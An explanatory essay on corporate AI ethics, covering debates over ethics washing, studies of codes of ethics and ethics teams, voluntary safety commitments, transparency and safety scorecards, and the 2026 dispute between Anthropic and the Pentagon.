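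Bietti argues that most ethics work inside companies rarely benefits society, because the employer sets its limits. Apple, for instance, barred its in-house philosopher, Joshua Cohen, from public appearances. The work also loses much of its value as moral inquiry if staff may correct a facial recognition program's errors but may not ask whether the police should have it. Even sincere efforts can mislead the public into thinking that a company has dealt with a problem. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft scaled back their facial recognition businesses in 2020, which she attributes to political pressure after the murder of George Floyd rather than to their ethics staff.

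Some critics say they never rejected ethics. Phan and colleagues write that the objection "stems from what ethics has become". If most critics agree with them, Bietti has fewer opponents than the term "ethics bashing" suggests, but she does have some. The blog Biopolitical Philosophy's *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026) describes the history of professional philosophy as largely one of "sell-outs" who defended the rich and powerful. Yet it also calls the rich and powerful "moral parasites", which gives some support to Bietti's claim that critics of ethics make moral judgments themselves.

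The blog's complaint about whom philosophers serve is harder to dismiss. If companies pay for university ethics labs, as Parviainen describes, moving ethics work out of the company doesn't make it independent. Bietti accepts this and says that bodies working on ethical AI should not depend wholly or mainly on company money.

### One word with several meanings

Green attributes part of the quarrel to people using "ethics" to mean different things. In the technology industry it can mean moral justice, a company's values, its legal risks or its compliance with rules, so two people can both ask for more ethics and want opposite policies. Green calls tech ethics a "terrain of contestation", where people mainly dispute what the word covers and who may define it.

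The reaction to Ochigame's article was partly a dispute of this kind. Some readers thought he had ignored the scholars and activists who use AI ethics to expose harm. But the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, who might seem to be one of those scholars, said many people like her don't describe their work as "ethical AI".

Green thinks AI companies are acting much like the biologists who met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to discuss genetic engineering. The organisers kept biological warfare and human genetic engineering off the agenda, and the scientists presented the rest as a technical problem that only biologists could handle. Green warns philosophers not to make superficial corporate ethics look respectable. He also tells critics that moral philosophy has much to offer their own arguments.

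His distinction is useful, but it can protect the critics' case from counterexamples. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team and helped to write a paper on the harms of large language models, a technology central to Google's business. Google tried to make the authors retract it, and both women lost their jobs. Green cites this to show the limits of corporate ethics, and it does, but it also shows that a corporate ethics team could produce serious criticism of its employer. Critics who count the company's reaction as "tech ethics" but not the paper will find by definition that tech ethics achieves little.

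*The AI Ethicist's Dirty Hands Problem* (Sætra, Coeckelbergh and Danaher, 2023) argues that anyone who discovers that AI is doing harm can either ally with big technology companies and "borrow" their power to change things, or avoid relying on them. Gebru and Mitchell's experience also bears on this choice. Staff inside a company can see a product before its release and talk to the people who could change it, but the company can withdraw the power it lends them. Even a failed attempt from inside may be useful, since Bietti thinks the public backlash after Gebru and Mitchell's dismissals may have done considerable good.

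In *AI ethics as subordinated innovation network*, Steinhoff (2023) tries to go beyond the charge of ethics washing and describes AI ethics as a source of innovation that remains subordinate to Big Tech. On this account, even a tool that reduces bias doesn't prove that ethics work is independent, because the company may want the tool. A better test would be whether an ethics team could stop a profitable product and keep its staff and budget afterwards.

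### The charge of "us-washing"

In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (March 2026), the Oxford philosopher Edward Harcourt examines the critics' own motives. He thinks people who blame AI for its bad values are often whitewashing themselves. He calls this "us-washing" and compares it to scapegoating, in which a community loads its faults onto an animal and feels purified. He also has no sympathy for ethics washing, which he compares to a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor.

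At a railway station, Harcourt noticed a sign on the back of a cash register telling staff to "smile when you give change". Requiring a smile treats the cashier as a tool for satisfying customers. He finds it unsurprising that humans with such working practices went on to build chatbots that commiserate with the bereaved. He also holds consumers responsible. People had learned to treat others as means to their own satisfaction long before chatbots, for example by listing their requirements for a partner in a lonely hearts column.

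This is a fair warning to critics who blame only companies for products that millions of people choose to use. Its weak point is the word "us", since the cashier presumably didn't write the sign and most customers never asked for it. Mühlhoff (2025), in *Power Aware Ethics of AI Manifesto*, argues that AI ethics must analyse power, exploitation and inequality, because large capital interests drive the technology. Everyone may share some responsibility for a chatbot's false sympathy, but those who designed it and profit from it could have more.

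The two sides could partly settle this by finding out what users want when they have a real choice. If people who knew how each worked kept choosing the sympathetic chatbot over an equally good plain one, critics should accept that the company was meeting a demand. If most preferred the plain one and companies still pushed the sympathetic one because it kept people talking longer, Harcourt's "us" would be too broad.

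### The factual disputes that remain

Evidence can help answer the five questions below, but no study can decide how much privacy a diagnosis is worth or how to divide blame between a company and its customers.

| Question | Critics should reconsider if | Defenders should reconsider if |
|---|---|---|
| Do principles affect developers? | Developers who know them make different choices even when no manager or rule requires it | Developers make the same choices with and without them |
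| Do companies keep their promises? | Companies keep specific promises that cost them sales | Companies weaken or drop promises once they become expensive |
| Does company money influence research? | Researchers with company funding ask the same awkward questions as others and publish the answers | They avoid certain topics or reach friendlier conclusions |
| What happens to law? | Legislators turn principles into binding rules that they would not otherwise have passed | Legislators drop or weaken bills because companies have published principles |
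| Who gains? | Workers and people affected by AI gain money or control because of an ethics statement | They gain only through laws, unions or protest, or not at all |

The question of who benefits from AI is awkward for the defenders, because outsiders can use a promise only if a company has made it, and few ethics statements mention sharing the gains.

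## Do codes and ethics teams change what developers do?

In 2018 the ACM revised its code of ethics for the first time since 1992. The association intends the code to "serve as a basis for ethical decision making". McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested whether it does in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), which asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 difficult situations. Reading the code made no statistically significant difference to their answers in any situation. Mittelstadt relies on this experiment when he argues for penalties.

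Each participant imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the backbone was the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 vignettes, each a short description of a dilemma, and for each one chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

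McNamara and colleagues first tried to collect dilemmas by interviewing software researchers, who couldn't remember any or were uneasy about discussing their own. They took seven of the vignettes from questions programmers had posted on a web forum and four from an earlier study of business students. They preferred vignettes that had divided a test group, because people don't need a code of ethics to answer easy questions.

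In one vignette, the developer can download company data to a personal hard drive to keep working at home. This resembles the case of an engineer who took home self-driving car code from Waymo before moving to Uber. In another, the developer must decide whether to write software that evades a test, much like the software in Volkswagen diesel cars that detected official emissions inspections and reduced pollution during them.

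The table shows the share of each group that chose the first of two actions in five of the vignettes. In the last two, the first action was to write the test-evading software and to download the data, respectively.

| Vignette | Professionals with the code | Professionals without it | Students with the code | Students without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property | 71% | 50% | 45% | 47% |
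| Responsibility to report | 71% | 59% | 79% | 68% |
| Collecting user data | 31% | 39% | 28% | 44% |
| Test-evading software | 43% | 38% | 17% | 21% |
| Taking company data home | 10% | 11% | 0% | 3% |

Forty-two of the 105 professionals were willing to write the test-evading software, and those who had read the code of ethics were no less willing than the rest. Among the students, knowing about the Volkswagen scandal seemed to matter more. When the researchers asked afterwards about news stories, 19 students mentioned the scandal, and none of them had chosen to write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44.

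McNamara and colleagues suggest that reminding developers of notorious cases may work better than giving them a code. This is plausible, but students weren't randomly assigned to know about the Volkswagen scandal. Those who follow corporate scandals may already be more scrupulous, and those who had just agreed to write the software had a reason not to mention Volkswagen. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, so the result can't be checked among professionals.

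### What the experiment could have detected

The experiment was too small to detect anything but a large effect. If half the professionals without the code would choose a certain action, the standard error of the difference in percentages between groups of 49 and 56 people is √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/49 + 1/56)), or about 10 percentage points. A real difference must be about 2.8 times the standard error for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold. That is 27 points for the professionals and 35 points for the students, whose groups were smaller.

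Even these figures are too favourable. Each of the 11 tests could produce a false positive by chance, so McNamara and colleagues rightly applied a stricter threshold. If the code affected only one vignette, the difference among professionals would have to be about 36 points to meet that threshold.

A code that changed one decision in ten would be useful, but this experiment would probably have missed an effect that small. The 21-point gap among professionals on intellectual property could be due to chance. It would be statistically significant as the only comparison, but 22 comparisons, 11 for each group, should produce about one such result by chance, and the students show no similar gap. The answers on reporting and on user data are more interesting because they differ in the same direction for both students and professionals, by 9 to 17 points. The experiment could neither confirm nor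 rule out effects of that size.

The study also can't show whether a code is better than saying nothing about ethics, because the researchers told both groups that ethics mattered to the company. Participants had only a few minutes with the text, whereas Seger's defence of principles concerns habits that people acquire over years of training. The company was imaginary, so nobody could lose a job for breaking the code. The conditions did favour the code in one respect, because participants had it in front of them just before they decided, while a working developer may have read it years ago or never.

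The result is good evidence that giving developers a code of ethics won't greatly change their choices. It is weak evidence about smaller effects and no evidence about training or enforcement.

### Codes with managers behind them

Research on other occupations is divided. McNamara and colleagues list six studies of simulated decisions in which people made fewer unethical choices when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect. One of the two was the study of business students whose design they had copied. In *The Effectiveness of Business Codes*, Kaptein and Schwartz attribute such conflicting results to inconsistent definitions, poor data and a lack of theory.

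How managers use a code seems to matter more than whether the company has one. *Toward Effective Codes* (Kaptein, 2011) examined a code's content, how often and how well the company communicated it, and whether senior and local managers built it into the organisation's work. Together with the existence of a code, these factors explained 32% of the differences in observed unethical behaviour, while the existence of a code explained very little by itself. This is an association, so it may partly reflect managers who care about ethics and would have run a more honest workplace without any code. The study also found that codes can do harm in some conditions.

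Mittelstadt's emphasis on penalties has some support. *Good apples in good barrels*, a study of code enforcement, cites pooled findings that strong enforcement reduces unethical behaviour, but they come from only a few studies. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, a meta-analysis by Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño of more than 30 years of research, found that several factors predicted what people did better than they predicted what people intended to do. McNamara and colleagues measured only intentions, so if the same holds for codes, their experiment would understate the effect of codes on real decisions.

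### What ethics staff run into

Besides showing developers a code of ethics, a company can hire an ethics team. Three groups of researchers have interviewed people who work on these teams or who raise objections without belonging to one.

*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) is based on interviews with 17 people, mostly team leaders, at well-known companies with large offices in California. It calls these people "ethics owners", because in company jargon the owner of a project is the person responsible for it. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology and consulting firms. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) uses a survey of 115 software engineers and interviews with 21 of them, most of whom were contractors or worked outside the big technology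 companies.

None of these samples is representative. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Widder and colleagues deliberately recruited engineers who had ethical concerns. The interviews can show how objections fail or succeed, but not how often they do.

Developers probably have more difficulty acting on ethical problems than noticing them. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports a survey of 421 developers by researchers in Oslo, in which more than half had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company. The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed mostly found their coworkers friendly and willing to help, but trouble started when helping took time. Executives set launch dates partly to impress investors, and product managers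 controlled the budget and the schedule. Teams often consulted the ethics staff when a model was already trained and the launch was close, so any serious recommendation meant a delay.

Measurement was a second obstacle. Technology companies often judge teams by one main figure, such as revenue or monthly users. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to find evidence that leaving its AI products unchanged would lose it more money than slowing them down. He never saw evidence strong enough to persuade anyone. The company didn't ask for similar proof that the products were harmless, so they stayed unchanged.

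The engineers wanted numbers from the ethics staff. When one interviewee recommended software for testing how well a model worked for different groups, the engineers asked whether the threshold was 80% or 85%. The bank with the loan program had the same difficulty.

Frequent reorganisations broke up the personal relationships that ethics work depended on. One intern had three bosses in three months. Some teams were nearly invisible to the people they were supposed to advise. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers at big companies whether their employer had an AI ethics team. Only one of the six who replied had heard of such a team. A director at another company told the researchers he had never needed to consult its fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

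Ali and colleagues call this decoupling, a term from the sociology of organisations for a gap between official policy, daily practice and results. They think the charge of ethics washing is too simple, because the staff are sincere and sometimes succeed. But success depends on which manager they deal with, and they bear the risk themselves. One man left a job because he expected that he would have to be the whistleblower and would have no protection. Several interviewees thought the risk was greater for women and members of minorities, who were often the most committed to the work.

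Metcalf and colleagues look for the cause in three beliefs common in the technology industry. The first is that it hires the best people, who can therefore handle ethics as they handle everything else. The second is that hard problems have technical solutions. The third is that the market sets the limits of what a company can do. "Ethics owners", the employees responsible for ethics, work within these beliefs even when they criticise them, partly because they would otherwise get no cooperation. They produce checklists and bias-detection software, which engineers find familiar, but a completed checklist can leave everyone thinking that ethics "has been done".

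Metcalf and colleagues compare this danger with the Challenger disaster of 1986, when the space shuttle broke apart after launch. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA's engineers and managers had followed their risk procedures conscientiously and had come to accept a growing danger as normal. The comparison is a warning about what ethics reviews might do, and the interviews don't establish that this had happened at any of the companies.

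They also found that companies learn mainly from one another's scandals, because companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch. This makes ethics teams hard to judge from outside, because the best evidence that a team works would be a harmful product that the company dropped. Interviews are one of the few ways to learn about such products, but people who have signed confidentiality agreements are the least likely to give them.

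### When objections succeed

An objection is more likely to succeed if the company can accept it without giving up anything it values. Widder and colleagues sorted the engineers' concerns by scope: a bug, an intended feature, a whole product, or the organisation's purpose.

Developers' concerns are easiest to resolve when the problem is a bug. An engineer who worked on simulations of construction cranes reported a safety problem when crane accidents were in the news, and the company investigated and found a data entry error. The same engineer later objected to a feature that rounded off the coordinates of houses and would have wrongly denied some owners flood insurance. He proposed adding a third answer, "maybe", for houses near a boundary. The client told him to do as she asked, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned. At a payday lender, another engineer saw no point in objecting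 because the only remedy would have been to close the business.

Some staff therefore disguise their objections. One researcher, worried that a facial identification system would lead to surveillance and bias, told his managers that the team was too small to build it. They agreed to a system that only checks whether two pictures show the same person. An interviewee in the study by Ali and colleagues rarely uses the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and instead offers to help them make a better product. These tactics sometimes work, but like the LinkedIn engineer's defence of fairness as good business, they fail when the harmful version is also the profitable one.

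Others succeeded because the company needed them. A developer of hospital software refused to rush out an update that he thought would endanger patients, and told his manager to write him up or fire him. The managers then reconsidered whether the update was necessary. A contractor resigned from a project and later learned that the client had cancelled it. But another engineer's employer hired a replacement, and the engineer wondered whether it would have been more ethical to stay and do the job badly. Engineers with savings and no dependants also found it easier to refuse, while some immigrants would have had to leave the country if they didn't find another job quickly.

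One case bears on the claim that employees can use a company's promises against it. An engineer on a job-matching program thought the organisation wasn't vetting employers properly. He quoted its code of ethics to senior managers as he tried to get them to invest more in the problem or stop the project. He told Widder and colleagues that a director, unable to fire him because of his contract, warned him that "your career here is like pretty much over". Although the code helped him make his case, it didn't protect him from the managers he was challenging.

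Formal rules can make it easier for employees to refuse work they object to. At one company, nobody had to work on software for military use, so an engineer with objections didn't need to threaten anyone. A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of every project. If the assessment classed the product as a "sensitive use", a committee had to approve it. These employees mostly liked the arrangement, which caught problems before anyone had promised a launch date. Interviewees elsewhere suggested modeling ethics reviews on security and privacy reviews, which were already routine at their companies.

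Ethics staff in both studies repeatedly mentioned support from the top. One of Ali's interviewees had been advised that getting the chief executive to adopt a single main fairness measure would change everything. The interviewees also agreed that laws with financial penalties would make executives take the subject seriously, and several hoped that legal standards would supply the thresholds engineers kept asking for. On the whole they wanted more law, though some worried about crude rules, such as a duty for every platform to collect demographic data about its users.

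### How to recognise a symbolic ethics office

In *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) propose judging an ethics office by its place in the organisation, since outsiders usually can't interview a company's staff. They call an office symbolic if it advertises itself as promoting ethical values but doesn't promote them, even if its members are thoughtful and sincere.

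They test whether an ethics office has power, which they define with a theory of organisations from 1971. A unit has power if it helps the organisation cope with uncertainty, if others couldn't easily do its job, and if it is central. A unit is central if its work connects with that of other units and closing it would quickly disrupt the whole organisation. An ethics office might meet these conditions if it is the only group able to get products through a strict regulator, or if customers or valuable employees would leave without it.

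Biddle and colleagues turn the theory into questions for journalists, auditors and regulators. These are the most revealing:

- Does the office set specific requirements for development teams, or only state values?
- Must some projects have its approval before they go ahead?
- Has it ever refused approval, and did the team comply?
- Are its budget and staff large enough for the number of projects?
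- Can current and former staff criticise the company freely?

They add that a company takes on a duty to answer such questions when it advertises its ethics office. If it refuses, that is some evidence that the office is symbolic, though the company might have another reason for silence. The last question has become more pressing since 2024, when current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns.

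The questions are better than the theory behind them, which suits units that production depends on, such as a factory's maintenance department. A company that removed an ethics office that stops dangerous products might well work faster, so by the test of disruption the office would look symbolic even though it had been preventing harm. Biddle and colleagues could reply that the disruption would come later, from regulators or customers, but then the office's power depends on whether those outsiders notice. A record of refused projects is a more direct sign of its power.

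Power isn't enough either, as Biddle and colleagues recognise. An ethics office may be too small for its task, apply its principles only when there is no deadline, or even use its authority to cover up misconduct. Biddle and colleagues haven't yet tried their questions on a range of companies, so nobody knows how often the answers would distinguish good offices from bad ones.

### Google's council, Gebru's team and Axon's board

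On 26 March 2019 Google announced an external council to advise it on issues such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. The members would work unpaid, meet four times a year and give advice that Google's developers could ignore. People inside and outside the company objected to the choice of members, and Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it.

Biddle and colleagues use Google's council as their main example of a symbolic office, and it fails badly on their questions. It could not have refused a project, and nobody's work depended on it. But it closed before it could give any advice, so we can't tell from this case whether Google would have listened. The critics who got it closed had mostly attacked its membership, but better members would not have given it more power.

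Timnit Gebru's team was inside Google and had expertise that the company couldn't easily replace, but it had no authority over the technology it criticised. Gebru left in December 2020 in the dispute over the paper on large language models. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) says she was fired, whereas Google said it had accepted her resignation. Many of the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed two years later, including people who had never worked at Google, mentioned her as proof of the risk they ran, especially those from minorities.

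Axon's board had more influence than Google's council, at least for a while. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on police body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 a majority of the board voted against a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers, the company's electric stun weapons. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced it would develop such drones for schools. The board objected publicly, Axon paused the project within days, and nine board members resigned.

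The company followed one of the board's recommendations and overrode another. Agreeing in 2019 meant giving up a possible product, which is more than many critics would expect from a board without a veto. But the board couldn't make the company consult it when the chief executive was in a hurry. Its members had more effect on the drones by objecting in public than by voting in private, and they could resign without losing their livelihoods, which few employees on an ethics team can do.

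### Competition and "ethics suppression"

Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, argues that competition weakens ethics teams without anyone deciding to get rid of them. He calls it "ethics suppression" when a company has formal ethical oversight that hardly affects its decisions. Unlike ethics washing, suppression concerns how oversight loses influence inside the company, and it can happen even where executives made their promises sincerely.

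He describes several ways this can happen. Shorter development cycles leave less time for review. Ethics staff may be able to advise but have nobody to appeal to when a product team ignores them. Responsibility may also be spread over so many departments that no one can stop a launch. These problems closely match the obstacles ethics staff described to Ali and colleagues, which makes the concept plausible.

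Frimpong's own evidence that competition undermines oversight is weaker. He compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using public documents and press reports, and coded all of them alone. He chose the four partly because they had documented controversies over governance, so he was likely to find some. To show that competition was the cause, he would need a similar company under less pressure, or evidence that oversight weakened as the pressure rose. His Google case includes the departures of Gebru and Mitchell, which came before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 set off the commercial race he describes. He found less visible conflict at Microsoft but still treats the company as an illustration of the risk, and if both open conflict and its absence fit the theory, public documents can't refute it.

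It is hard for outsiders to judge Microsoft's decision in 2023 to lay off one of its AI ethics teams and, the company said, move people into product teams. Biddle and colleagues would accept either arrangement in principle, since an ethics office can be powerful as an independent watchdog or through staff who work alongside developers. The interviews give reasons for and against the change. Ethics staff who sit with a product team can raise a problem early, when developers are most likely to adopt their suggestions. But they may then answer to the manager whose launch they would have to delay. Whether Microsoft's ethics staff kept the authority to stop a product matters more than which team they belong to.

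Many organisations outside the technology industry now face the same problem when they use AI. Blasco-Arcas and Lee (2026), in *Sceptical by design*, cite figures that 75% of organisations have policies on using AI, but fewer than half check their systems for accuracy or misuse. They suggest that managers look for one occasion in the past year when an internal doubt changed a decision to deploy AI. If managers can't find one, the organisation may have been lucky, but they have little reason to believe that its policy works.

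Even real controls can miss the part of a system that causes harm. Meta had restricted how advertisers could target job advertisements on Facebook, but this did not stop Facebook's own delivery algorithm from sorting people by sex. The algorithm showed advertisements for mechanics almost entirely to men and those for preschool teachers almost entirely to women. In October 2025 the French rights ombudsman ruled that this was sex discrimination. A Dutch human rights body had reached the same conclusion four months earlier.

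## Do companies keep their promises when keeping them is costly?

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would test their models for dangers, protect them from thieves and tell the public what the models could and couldn't do. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The promises were voluntary, and the White House set up no way to check whether companies kept them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, searched the companies' own publications for evidence that they had kept their promises. The companies scored about 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

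The White House set out eight commitments in three pages. Wang and colleagues split the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators and decided what would count as evidence for each. For example, companies had promised to empower their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse of a product. To earn that point, a company had to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. Two researchers separately scored 16 companies on every indicator, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement arose because the promises were vague.

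The table gives the results for ten of the 30 indicators.

| Promise | Companies that earned the point, of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report uses for which the model is unsuitable | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Belong to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
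| Test for every danger that the White House listed | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Companies mostly did best on promises that demanded little of them. A company that describes what its model can do is also advertising it, and all 16 earned the point for joining a forum by belonging to a government consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let a federal institute test their models. This pattern doesn't explain every score, though. None of the companies earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, which companies of this size could easily afford to do.

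### What a score of zero means

Wang and colleagues gave a company zero on any indicator for which they found no public evidence, even if the company was quietly doing what it had promised. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. The scores therefore reflect both what companies did and how much they disclosed.

This matters most for the security of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. The average score on weight security was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (Wang and colleagues also give an average of 22.9%, which doesn't match the scores they report for individual companies.) Some of the 11 hardly develop models of their own, so they had little to protect. Others may have stayed silent because describing their defences would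 help an attacker. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to earn two of the three points, so a company can evidently disclose some of its security measures without compromising them.

Other scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92% on the promise to mark audio and images made by AI, but half of them made no models that produce either, and most of those received the full score because they had nothing to mark. Leaving that commitment out would lower the overall average by about six points. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that undermined it.

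The study also can't show what companies would have done if they had promised nothing. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises already suited the first group's business better. To tell whether the promises changed what companies did, researchers would need a record of each company's practices before it signed, or a comparison with similar companies that refused. Wang and colleagues suggest that future signatories publish a report after six months saying what they did for each commitment and what they changed because of it.

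### Newer scorecards of transparency and safety

Outsiders can check whether a company keeps a promise only if it publishes the relevant information, and by one measure companies now publish less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose where their training data came from and how much computing power a model needed. The average score rose from 37 in the first edition in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14. Two of the researchers also worked on the White House study, so the two scorecards share much of their method.

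Several changes lowered the average without any company becoming more secretive. Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators, adding questions about how companies acquire data and monitor the use of their models. They also scored some companies for the first time, including xAI. In 2024 every company in the index submitted a report on itself, and many disclosed new facts in it. In 2025 six companies didn't submit one, so the researchers had to look for the information themselves. One of the six was Mistral, a French company whose score fell by 37 points.

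The makeup of the sample doesn't fully explain the fall, because Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored lower than the year before, by 11 points on average. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31. Some companies stopped disclosing facts they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, for example, gave figures for computing power, energy and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

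The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on safety more broadly. For its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven outside experts read evidence on nine companies, sorted into 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Each expert graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The evidence went up to 3 June and came mainly from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

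| Company | White House promises with public evidence, end of 2024 | Change in transparency score, 2024 to 2025 | Safety grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | −14 | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | −5 | C+ |
| Google | 77% | −6 | C (Google DeepMind) |
| Meta | 67% | −29 | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | −2 | Not graded |
| Mistral | Did not sign | −37 | F |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the safety index after publishing a more detailed account of the risks it looks for and how its models might cause them. Elon Musk's xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there and criticised the company over reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of others, including minors. For the first time, xAI also did not answer the survey. Part of the change in rankings may come from indicators for serious incidents and military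 use, which the index had added since the previous edition.

The experts had wide discretion, so their own views matter too. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risks, and several of the experts share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that let customers download a model and add their own safeguards. A panel more worried about bias or monopoly might have ranked the companies differently.

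A good grade doesn't mean a company kept its promises. The experts concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic still kept its C+, and Meta's grade rose. Because the grades draw on 37 indicators, a company can make up for a broken promise by publishing more about something else. Individual promises are better evidence of what companies do when keeping a promise is against their interests.

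### Google's promise on weapons and surveillance

In 2018 Google promised not to pursue certain AI applications, including weapons and surveillance that violates accepted norms. Keeping that promise meant giving up some defence work, which Google did at first. It let its contract for analysing drone footage lapse. In October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure that the work would fit its principles. Google added that it lacked some of the certifications the contract required, so withdrawing may have cost it less than the contract was worth.

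On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, defended the change in a blog post, saying that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Google still said it would work in line with international law and human rights, but it no longer ruled out weapons. The Future of Life Institute counts Google DeepMind among several companies that went from banning military work to seeking it between 2024 and 2026.

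Nobody outside Google could have stopped it from removing its list of AI uses it had promised not to pursue. Its employees had forced the company to make that promise, and only they had a record of enforcing it. Staff at Google DeepMind have since objected to military contracts, and some have complained of retaliation, but Google has not restored the list.

Google at least withdrew the promise openly, making it clear that it no longer applies. But any engineer who had joined because of the list had no say in its removal. The case fits the critics' prediction that companies drop promises once keeping them becomes expensive, although this one lasted more than six years and probably cost Google some business.

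### Anthropic's two decisions in February 2026

In one week of February 2026, Anthropic kept one costly promise and gave up another. On 24 February the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept new terms for military use of its Claude models. The same day, Anthropic published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped its earlier commitment to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough. Two days later it refused Hegseth's demand.

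Anthropic kept a promise that limited what its customers could do. It had relaxed its terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion. Hegseth wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon argued that it couldn't let a private company dictate how the military uses its tools in an emergency, as S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reported.

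Refusing was expensive for Anthropic. It had been negotiating a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, a label for products that an adversary might use to infiltrate or sabotage military systems. Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Anthropic's executives said the label could cost the company billions of dollars in business, according to OODA Loop's *US judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting*.

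Anthropic sued, with mixed results. Judge Rita Lin suspended the label in March and ruled on 27 August that it was unlawful and violated the company's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic while claiming to fear sabotage by the company. But the Pentagon had also excluded Claude under a second law, and on 25 September an appeals court upheld that decision two to one. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic was weighing its options.

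The government punished Anthropic for keeping a voluntary commitment, whereas critics of such commitments usually complain that nobody can punish a company for breaking one. No law required Anthropic to refuse the new terms, and it could have ended the dispute at any time by accepting them. This is good evidence that companies sometimes keep promises that cost them sales.

The promise was narrow, however. The Future of Life Institute's experts criticised Anthropic's military work, including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that reportedly killed around 120 children during the American campaign against Iran. When journalists asked Amodei about the company's possible role, he said he didn't know how the military had used Claude. He added that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human had made the final decision. Anthropic kept its promise not to sell Claude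 for certain uses. But if it can't see how the military uses its models, it can't be sure that the military stays within those limits, and nobody else outside the military can be sure either.

### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

Anthropic gave up a promise about its own conduct. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted safeguards into levels and required stricter ones as models became more dangerous. According to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards fall behind.

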